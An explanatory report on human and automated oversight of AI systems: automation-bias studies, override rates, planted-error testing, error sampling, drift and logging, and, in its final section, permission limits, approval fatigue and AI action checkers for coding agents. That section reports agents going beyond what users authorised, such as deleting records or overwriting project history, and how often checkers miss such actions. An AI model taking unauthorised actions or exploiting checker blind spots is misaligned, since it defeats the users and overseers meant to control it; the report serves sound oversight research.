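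Training people about AI is a popular safeguard, but a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan suggests it has limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% did so. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from the effects of the errors.

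### Advice that discriminates

Doubts about human review predate chatbots. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict, with the help of a risk score, whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss a court date. The workers predicted less accurately than the score alone and could not tell how accurate the score was. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants. Green then examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. A defender of human review could reply that experts would do better than online workers, who have no professional training.

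The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested this with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for money. In the hiring version, they added up numbers for five minutes, and the professional's pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

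One group of professionals decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the disadvantage for men disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Neither the warning nor having a human make the final choice blocked the tool's bias.

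The professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when its overall grades differed by two points, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and reject automation bias as the explanation. Bad advice still influenced the professionals even though they ignored a lot of good advice. This is possible because people can fail to notice a small influence on each decision, even when it adds up to a pattern over thousands of applicants.

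The stakes were only a few euros, and a recruiter who has to work with the new colleague for years would probably take more care. But 13 participants who joined follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and real employers exert more pressure to do this than an experiment can. The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

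Human review has done better in some other settings. NERDS, a research group in Denmark, compared lists of job candidates drawn up by recruiters, by an AI system and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and more deliberation made them fairer. The lists that recruiters and the AI produced together were the fairest. These recruiters could search for further candidates after seeing the AI's suggestions, whereas the professionals in the European experiment could only pick one of two people. The recruiters' more active role may explain part of the difference. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, is consistent with this explanation, since it found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output.

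### Why the override rate proves little

An employer that wants to show that its reviewers are awake will often quote the override rate, the share of AI outputs that they reject or change. It depends on three quantities. If *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override, then

override rate = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

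The first term counts justified overrides and the second counts mistaken ones. The employer can read the override rate from its logs, but none of the three quantities on the right. Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. In each row of this table, the reviewers override 100 of the month's 10,000 rankings, or 1%:

| Situation | Wrong rankings before review | Wrong rankings after review |
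|---|---|---|
| The tool gets 1% wrong, and reviewers catch every error | 100 | 0 |
| The tool gets 2% wrong, and reviewers catch half | 200 | 100 |
| The tool gets 2% wrong, and reviewers catch none but override 100 correct rankings | 200 | 300 |
| The tool gets 10% wrong, and reviewers catch a tenth | 1,000 | 900 |

A manager who sees only the 1% override rate cannot tell the first row, where review is perfect, from the third, where it is harmful. Setting a target makes things worse, because reviewers who must override 2% of decisions can meet it by changing decisions at random.

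The knee study shows how the formula works with real data, since the researchers knew the right answers. The AI's error rate was about 9%, the clinicians caught about 67% of its errors, and they wrongly rejected its correct answers less than 1% of the time. This gives an override rate of nearly 7%, which an auditor might find reassuring even though the clinicians missed about a third of the AI's errors.

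Trends in the override rate are no easier to interpret. If the employer's rate falls from 1% to 0.5% over a year, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the cases.

### Planting errors to measure review

The employer can measure *d* directly by planting errors. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The employer could take old applications whose correct ranking it has established, give them wrong rankings and mix them into the reviewers' daily work. Software would have to remove the planted applications before they affected the real list.

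Suppose it plants 50 such errors in a month and the reviewers catch 20. The estimate of *d* is 40%. With only 50 trials, chance matters a lot, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.14

or roughly 26% to 54%. That is a wide range, but it rules out the claim that the reviewers catch nearly everything. Planting 200 errors and catching 80 would narrow it to between 33% and 47%.

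The employer can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers miss. Say the reviewers made 100 overrides that month, not counting the planted cases. A second person rechecks all 100 with plenty of time and finds that 80 were justified. If those 80 are 40% of the tool's errors, the tool made about 200 errors and the reviewers missed about 120. Allowing for the uncertainty in *d*, the number missed is between 70 and 220. The other 20 overrides were mistakes, which puts *f* at about 0.2%.

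This method depends on the planted errors resembling real ones. If the employer plants absurd rankings, such as a brain surgeon ranked last for a surgeon's job, its reviewers will look better than they are. Unusually subtle errors can make them look worse. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know a test is running, so it is better to plant a few errors all the time.

Testing whether reviewers catch the tool's errors also requires someone to know the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why this is hard for questions of fairness. A provider may define fairness with a statistical measure, but an overseer protecting job applicants would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context and judicial intuition. If the correct outcome is unsettled, it is difficult to show that automation bias caused a reviewer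 to make the wrong decision. The employer can plant a test application whose foreign degree the tool has misread as no degree, but it would struggle to plant a ranking that is slightly unfair to older women, because its own lawyers might disagree about whether the ranking was wrong.

Planting errors in the tool's rankings to see whether reviewers catch them involves watching employees, but it differs from user monitoring because it tests whether a wrong ranking would have reached an applicant. If reviewers miss the errors, the employer should change the review or the tool, for example by giving reviewers more time per application.

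The employer could still misuse the results to rank its staff, and such small samples would be weak evidence for a ranking. If each of the two reviewers faces 25 planted errors and one catches ten, the confidence interval for that person's catch rate runs from about 21% to 59%, so a colleague who catches 14 is not reliably better. Scores that reward only catches would also encourage people to override anything doubtful, so the employer needs to track mistaken overrides too.

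### Changing how people review

Advice on reducing automation bias is easier to find than evidence that it works. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of existing reviews, found that the reviews generally presented remedies as recommendations or design principles and did not compile evidence of their effects, although individual experiments exist.

Reviewers are often advised to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This should counter automation bias, because a reviewer who has already written down "strong candidate" has to notice the disagreement when the tool ranks that person 9,300th. The knee study gives a rough idea of how often such disagreements would be useful. Working alone, the clinicians were right on about 77% of the scans that the AI got wrong, so comparing answers would have flagged most of the AI's errors. But they were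 also wrong on about 12% of the scans that the AI got right, and there were far more of those. The AI was right in about 60% of the disagreements where one side was right. Judging first therefore identifies cases to reconsider, but the reviewer still has to work out who made the mistake.

The method also uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. It may not be the best order for every task, since the NERDS researchers found a benefit when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates by hand. They measured gender fairness, not accuracy, so both results can be true. Judging first seems better for the employer's reviewers, who check a finished ranking and do not search for new candidates.

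A system could also require reviewers to give a reason when they accept a ranking. Many systems require one only for overrides, which makes accepting the quicker option for a tired reviewer with 249 other rankings to get through. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that difference. This fits with the finding in *Check the box!* that closer verification affects decisions, but reviewers can fill in a text box without verifying anything. After a week, many would probably paste in a standard sentence. A question that requires a fact from the application, such as the applicant's most relevant job, would be harder to answer without reading it. However, 20 seconds of typing would take up almost a fifth of the 108 seconds a reviewer has for each ranking.

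A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 40% of errors, both miss an error 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. That large gain depends on independence, but both reviewers see the same ranking from the same tool, and an application that misleads one may well mislead the other. If the second reviewer can also see that the first has approved, the gain could be close to zero. If the employer has the same two people check every ranking twice, each check gets only 54 seconds. The employer might do better to reserve second reviews for the cases where an error would matter most.

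Showing reviewers the AI's reasons seems to help less than one might expect. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a study in which systematically biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly offset the harm. The professionals in the European hiring experiment saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, and the generic AI still influenced them. An explanation may help a reviewer who is already suspicious, but a plausible one can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

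Some researchers propose hiding the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it over part of the range where it was uncertain. The researchers estimated that withholding its diagnosis in such cases would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by combining results from the two earlier rounds and did not run a new test with clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also a simulation, found that hiding weak predictions could improve on humans working alone, but that it was better to hide nothing when the AI was more accurate than the people. The approach does not address errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

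Reviewers could also learn from their results. Participants in the European experiment complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. Planted errors would supply some of this feedback, because the software can tell a reviewer within seconds that they have accepted a wrong ranking. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the European research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It also concludes that individual oversight is not enough and calls for a wider system with continuous monitoring of outcomes.

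### When reviewers lose the skill

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could recognise a wrong output with enough time and attention. That ability can fade if the AI does most of the work. Bauer argues that the output does not show whether the reviewer still has the ability, and that the ability decays precisely when the system performs well.

A more accurate tool gives reviewers less practice at spotting errors. At an error rate of 2%, each of the employer's reviewers sees about five wrong rankings a day. If the provider cuts the rate to 0.2%, each sees one every two days. The applicants are much better off, but the reviewers go long stretches in which agreeing with the tool is always right. New recruits may have even less experience to rely on if they have never ranked applications by hand.

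The medical experiments suggest how much losing expertise could matter. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the knee study, specialists were right 96.5% of the time without the AI, compared with 79.0% for clinicians with no training in sports medicine. Those clinicians gained the most from the AI, so they have the strongest reason to use it before they have learned to work without it. These figures compare different people and do not follow anyone over time, so they show the value of experience but not how quickly people lose it.

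An employer could maintain this skill by having reviewers rank some applications without the tool. At five minutes each, ten applications a day would take each reviewer 50 minutes, a ninth of the working day. The employer could plant errors to test whether this is enough practice, but it would need many of them. If reviewers caught 40% of 50 planted errors in January and 25% of 50 in June, the drop could still be due to chance. With 200 errors each time, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

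## Monitoring an AI system across many decisions

Even an alert, skilled reviewer sees only some of the cases, so a mistake the ranking tool keeps making with foreign degrees can look like a few odd results. System-level monitoring can expose the pattern. It can also show that the tool makes more errors for one group of applicants than for another, or that its accuracy is declining too slowly for anyone to notice from day to day.

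The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had this problem with an AI tool that outlines arteries on CT scans. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool often crashed without producing an outline. Specialists reported the crashes one by one, but each case looked unique. The team found the cause only when it put the cases together for an annual review. The tool was crashing on the large images and thin slices that the hospital's new scanners often produced. The team stopped sending such scans to the tool and developed a new model for them. Until then, the tool had often run for over an hour before crashing, and a specialist typically needed 44 minutes without its outline, compared with 19 minutes with it.

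Unlike a crash, a wrong ranking can go unnoticed because it looks just like a right one, so the employer has to look for it.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The employer needs a record of every ranking, including the application, the version of the tool and what later happened to the applicant. At the end of the month, software picks 500 of the 10,000 rankings at random. An experienced recruiter who had no part in the original decisions reads those 500 applications without seeing the tool's rankings and judges where each applicant belongs. No two recruiters would put 10,000 people in the same order, so the employer has to decide beforehand how far a ranking must be from the recruiter's judgment to count as an error.

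The random choice matters because if the employer checked only rankings that somebody had complained about, it would overestimate the error rate and miss errors that applicants cannot notice.

Suppose the recruiter finds 10 errors among the 500 rankings. The estimated error rate is 2%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.012

or about 0.8% to 3.2%. Across all 10,000 rankings, that means somewhere between 80 and 320 errors. The formula is rough when a sample contains so few errors, and a more careful one (the Wilson interval) gives about 1.1% to 3.6%.

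At five minutes per application, the check takes about 42 hours. It corrects 10 rankings and leaves about 190 wrong. Reading all 10,000 applications would take 833 hours, roughly the work the employer bought the tool to avoid.

The sample becomes more useful if the errors have a common cause. Suppose 7 of the 10 errors involve applicants with foreign degrees, who make up only 30 of the 500 people in the sample. The employer can then search its records for everyone with a foreign degree who applied that month. If there are 600, rereading their applications takes 50 hours, compared with 42 for the original sample, and could correct about 140 errors.

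To measure the tool's own errors, the sample has to come from its original rankings. A sample of the final list, after recruiters have made their changes, measures the errors that reach applicants, and that number also depends on how many errors the recruiters catch.

### Why small groups slip through

The problem with foreign degrees was easy to spot in the sample because the tool got almost a quarter of those cases wrong. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 applicants are over 60, and that the tool gets 6% of them wrong, compared with about 1.8% of everyone else. The tool is then more than three times as likely to make an error on an older applicant.

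A random sample of 500 would contain about 20 applicants over 60. There is about a 29% chance (0.94²⁰) that it includes no errors among them, and about a 66% chance that it includes at most one. If the recruiter finds one error among the 20, the estimated rate for the group is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The employer could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference between age groups, even though the difference is large.

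The employer can compare the groups more reliably, without reading more applications, by drawing 250 from applicants over 60 and 250 from everyone else. It can expect about 15 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The difference is four percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 7.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To estimate the overall error rate, the employer must weight the two results by each group's share of all applicants. Otherwise, it would count 20 errors in 500 and put the rate at 4%, about twice the real figure.

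This only works if the employer knows who belongs to the group. Dates of birth are often on file, but ethnicity and disability may not be.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Some AI systems make predictions that people can soon check. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, that predicts whether patients will miss appointments. Over eight months, the researchers logged 2.9 million predictions and compared them with what patients did. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who came, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who missed it about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

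The log also showed an error that the average had hidden. For evening appointments, the model predicted a no-show rate of 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the 2.9 million records, but that is still over 2,000 cases, enough to show such a large gap clearly.

The employer cannot check its rankings this way. If it interviews the top 500 applicants and hires 50, it will eventually learn how well those 50 do the job, but never how a strong applicant ranked 9,300th would have done. A tool that ranked every applicant with a foreign degree at the bottom could look excellent if the employer judged the tool only by how its new employees performed.

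Independent judgement of a random sample avoids this problem, because a recruiter can assess a rejected application as easily as a successful one. Radiology has a similar problem when an AI system declares chest X-rays normal and no radiologist looks at them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should report on a random selection of those X-rays. The employer could likewise interview a few low-ranked applicants picked at random. With an error rate of 2%, though, 20 such interviews a month would find a wrongly ranked applicant less than once every two months, so they are a poor way to measure the tool. They would mainly help to test how well the recruiter judges the sampled applications.

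### A British fraud model and a Swedish one

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. Requests that the model scores as high-risk go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness over the year to March 2025, during which the department paid 1.4 million advances.

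Staff also receive a random sample of requests, including some the model scored as low-risk, which gives some idea of how much fraud the model misses. They see neither the score nor whether the model referred the request, so they cannot simply agree with the model. Requests the model flagged turned out to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in the random sample.

The department then compared groups on how likely the model was to refer their requests and how likely those referrals were to be correct. It counts a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

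| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 times | 0.23 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

The model works badly for people aged 55 to 65, whom it refers far more often and with less reason. The exact ratio of 49 for the oldest group is unreliable because these claimants make up only 0.1% of the data, and the department advises caution. The difference is still too large for chance to explain.

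The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, which could mean that the model referred more of them because more of their requests were fraudulent. But the share of mistaken referrals was also about the same, so the group with 2.27 times as many referrals had about 2.27 times as many mistaken ones. People whom staff then approved were typically delayed by one day. A referral counted as correct if a member of staff declined the request, so if staff were stricter with non-UK nationals, the model would look more accurate than it was.

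Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could test. It uses data from its equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of claimants answer, and too few of the claimants the model referred had done so. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

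The department decided to retrain the model but kept using it in the meantime, citing "minimal concerns" about discrimination. Trendall reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is a small benefit to weigh against the extra checks on older people and foreigners.

The IMA, an outside body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also examined the model and closed its case in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA relies partly on classified information and accepts the department's assurance that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. That is only partly reassuring, because other facts about a claim can be closely related to nationality. The referral figures show a disparity whether or not the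 model uses nationality directly.

Random checks helped expose a similar problem in Sweden. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes a model the social insurance agency used to select people for benefit investigations. Women were over 1.5 times as likely as men to be selected, although random checks had shown women made no more mistakes in their applications. The agency suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authorities suspend 'discriminatory' AI model*.

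### Drift and when to stop

An AI system can become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the world it works in has changed. Specialists call this drift. For example, the ranking tool might do worse after universities introduce a new type of degree. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The review warns against treating this figure as the share of medical tools that will decline, and describes drift as a risk rather than a certainty.

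Monthly samples are slow to reveal a small rise in errors. If the tool's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the employer can expect 15 errors in its sample of 500 instead of 10, which could easily be chance. To detect the change reliably by comparing two months, it would need samples of about 3,800 each. But it can add up the results over time. After six months at 3%, its samples would contain about 90 errors instead of the 60 expected at 2%, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. A method called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") does this continuously, by adding up small deviations until the total crosses a limit.

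Software can compare this month's applications and scores with last month's, or count them, without anyone reading an application. The Mayo Clinic team runs 17 algorithms that together process over 10,000 cases a week, and the weekly count for two of them dropped to zero. In one case, the hospital had changed the descriptions attached to its scans, so the software no longer recognised the ones it should process. Counts and score patterns are easy to monitor, but they only show that something has changed. The employer would still have to draw a sample to learn whether its rankings had got worse.

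*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. The employer could investigate at 15 errors in a monthly sample of 500 and suspend the tool at 25. If the true error rate stays at 2%, a sample will reach 15 errors by chance about 8% of the time, or roughly one false warning a year. If the true rate jumps to 5%, a sample is almost certain to reach 15 but has only about an even chance of reaching 25. The employer should therefore respond to a warning by quickly drawing a second sample instead of waiting for the next monthly one.

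Hospitals get false warnings too. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues used CUSUM to track how much better an alarm system predicted circulatory failure in men than in women. The gap briefly crossed the warning limit and then shrank again, probably because some time periods contained very few patients. A team that retrained the system immediately would have been reacting largely to noise. Although the warning was false, the system was less accurate for women over the whole study.

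Suspending the tool also requires a way to work without it. The employer would need about six full-time recruiters to read every application, and if it has only two, managers will be tempted to raise the suspension threshold when the tool reaches it. A narrower suspension is easier. The employer could take foreign degrees out of the automatic ranking and have people read those 600 applications, much as the Mayo Clinic stopped sending its tool the scans that made it crash.

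When the provider releases a corrected version, the employer should test it before using it and keep the old version available. *High Time for Pathology AI* also advises finding the cause of a decline before retraining, since retraining won't help if the problem is a changed file format.

### What the log has to contain

All these checks depend on records that a log of user activity usually lacks. The two entries below, both invented, show the difference:

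| | User activity log | AI system log |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what it concerns | A recruiter | Applicant 4,117 |
| Event | The recruiter typed a prompt into a chatbot | The tool placed the applicant at position 9,300 |
| Input | The text of the prompt | The application as the tool read it, and the job description |
| Software | The name of the chatbot | The tool's version and settings |
| Result | Whether a filter blocked the prompt | The score, the position and any change a reviewer made |
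| Added later | The result of the security investigation | The hiring decision, and the correct ranking if someone checked it |

Only the second entry allows someone to check the ranking and search for others like it.

A log of an AI system can also identify its users. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a format with nine fields for each use of a medical AI system. One field records the user, and others record the model, the patient, the inputs, the outputs, later outcomes and feedback.

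The Bern unit shows why the inputs matter. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, the system's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even among patients who got worse within the next eight hours. A doctor might have found the falling score reassuring, although it reflected only old data. Earlier tests had largely missed the problem because they left out periods when key measurements were missing. The researchers found it by comparing each score with the age of its data, which they could not have done from a log of scores alone.

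In the same log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, at similar rates for patients who later deteriorated and those who remained stable. The unit therefore stopped sending alarms from that hour to doctors.

The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* sets out what logs should do under the AI Act. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent it to its members for comment in May 2026 and lists publication for May 2027. The draft, which is mainly for providers, requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, partly to help deployers monitor its operation. If a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

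The draft gives changes in the accuracy of an AI's predictions as an example of an event that a log can record. But software cannot record a fall in accuracy unless it has correct answers to compare with the predictions. For a tool that ranks applications, people produce those answers by reading a sample of the applications.

The draft defines traceability as being able to verify from the logs that a system operated as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The employer's tool could pass that test in a month when it got 200 rankings wrong, if the version placed on the market makes the same errors.

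A second draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, to which the first refers, gives more detail on the contents of a log. It describes entries with a time, a source, an event type and data such as inputs and outputs. Its list of events that should trigger logging includes drift, unwanted bias and human intervention. According to the draft, developers often cannot know what is important to log until the system is in use.

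### When the provider has the model and the deployer has the results

The Mayo Clinic and the DWP built their own models, so the people who found a problem worked for the organisation that could fix it. But the hypothetical employer bought its tool from a provider. The provider knows how the tool works, when it changed and perhaps how it performs for other customers, while the employer has the applications and knows whom it interviewed and hired.

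The employer can still measure errors on its own, because sampling requires only the applications and the rankings. Mount Sinai did much the same with its appointment model, which it had bought from the software company Epic, but it has its own AI assurance lab, which few employers have. An employer that finds a fault in a bought tool can correct individual rankings, limit what it uses the tool for, press the provider for a fix or stop using the tool, but it cannot retrain the tool itself.

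Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that a provider's update can change an AI system's behaviour without the customer noticing. They work for the consultancy Thoughtworks, which has an interest in selling such advice, but there is also independent evidence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave different answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers asked them again several months later.

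The employer can guard against this by regularly running the tool on the same few hundred old applications, whose correct rankings it has established. It should run each one several times, because some AI systems vary their answers even without an update. Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions about patients' records at a San Diego hospital, and its repeated answers to the same question matched 95.4% of the time on average. If the employer knows how much its own tool normally varies, it can tell when an update has made a difference. The contract should also require the provider to announce updates and to give the employer access to the logs.

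Small deployers need more help from the provider. A company that receives 300 applications a year can expect about six errors if the error rate is 2%. If its applicants resemble those in the example, only 12 will be over 60. With so few, the company could not tell whether the tool treats older people worse, even if it reread every application. A provider with 40 such customers could combine their results and study 480 older applicants.

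Customers can combine their results without handing over the applications. Each could check its own sample and send the provider only the number of errors in each group. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* explores a similar shared service for medical AI, so far only in simulation. The customers would have to agree on what counts as an error, which is probably harder for job applications than for X-rays.

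Neither employers nor AI providers have much incentive to start monitoring. An employer that discovers it wrongly rejected two dozen older applicants has produced evidence those applicants could use against it, and a provider that publishes its error rates may lose sales to one that doesn't. Even in medicine, where errors can kill, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

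## Overseeing AI agents that act for a user

Checking a sample of results works for the ranking tool because the tool does the same job 10,000 times a month. An AI agent is harder to check this way because it carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and the series can be different every time.

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent, "Arrange interviews with the 20 best applicants for the warehouse job." The agent takes 200 actions, including opening applications, comparing calendars, booking rooms, sending invitations and updating the applicant database. It finds two records under the same name, treats them as duplicates and deletes one. The records belonged to different people, so one of them no longer has an application.

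The employer's prompt log contains one sensible sentence that breaches no policy, and it would contain the same sentence if the agent had deleted nothing. To find the mistake, the employer would need a record of the agent's actions.

In programming, AI agents already take many actions for each request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Prompts from novices led to about five actions, compared with 12 for experts, so the people best able to spot a bad action also have the most actions to check. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, where the chains of actions may well be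 longer.

Harm can also build up over many actions that look acceptable one at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A reviewer who looked at a single sale would have seen a low price but not the overall loss.

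### Limits on what the agent can do

A deployer can restrict an agent's permissions before it starts. For example, a recruiter's agent without permission to delete records cannot delete an application, even if it badly misreads the database. Enforcing such a limit usually involves checking only the type of action and its target, and it doesn't require anyone to watch the agent.

Choosing the limits is difficult. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested AI models that decide which permissions an agent needs for each task. The strictest of the options it compared in detail withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. A less strict option did so in 11%, but left the agents with more permissions they could misuse. An employer will probably loosen the limits if its agent fails at a fifth of its tasks.

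Users also loosen approval requirements. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

Even well-chosen permissions can allow harm when combined. The recruiter's agent has to read applications and send emails, but those two permissions also let it email one applicant's medical details to another.

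### Asking the user to approve each action

An approval prompt pauses an agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. A recruiter who uses an agent to arrange interviews therefore also has to oversee it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this double role is too demanding. Users have to pursue their own goal while tracking the agent's plan and judging the side effects of each step, using dense technical information that arrives faster than they can read it. After enough prompts they stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

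An approval prompt shows the user a single action, usually with little context. A recruiter who sees "Delete record 4,117?" can't tell from the prompt that the record belongs to a different person with the same name. Even at ten seconds each, answering 200 prompts would take over half an hour.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may find plans easier to judge than commands, or they may disagree with plans more often.

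Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

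The testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own projects may do better. But even if those programmers caught three times as many, they would still miss about 59%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an agent that it wants to interrupt people less often.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An earlier Anthropic study, which the news site The Decoder reported on in February 2026, found that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.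 Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which Baum and Laux would describe as a move from in the loop to on the loop. The interruption rate doesn't show how closely they were watching the rest of the time.

### Automated checks of each action

An automated check uses a second AI model to decide whether the agent may take its next action. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

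The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a fast filter that gives only a yes-or-no result and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with longer reasoning before deciding.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive excuse could lead the checker to a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they could contain hostile instructions. In the recruiter's case, the checker would receive a request to arrange interviews and a command to delete a record. It could block the deletion because nobody had asked for it, but it couldn't detect that the two records belonged to different people.

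The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic had planted for its testers, or 89%, far more than the testers caught. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Those commands were dangerous in themselves, but an action can also be harmful only because the user never authorised it, which is harder to judge. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

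*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers in three coding agents on actions outside the authorised scope. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of them, Codex's missed 92%, and Qwen Code's missed 80%. When the researchers gave the checkers a statement of what the user had authorised, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, between 20% and 26% for Codex, and 20% for Qwen Code. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The Claude Code result is based on only 24 out-of-scope actions.

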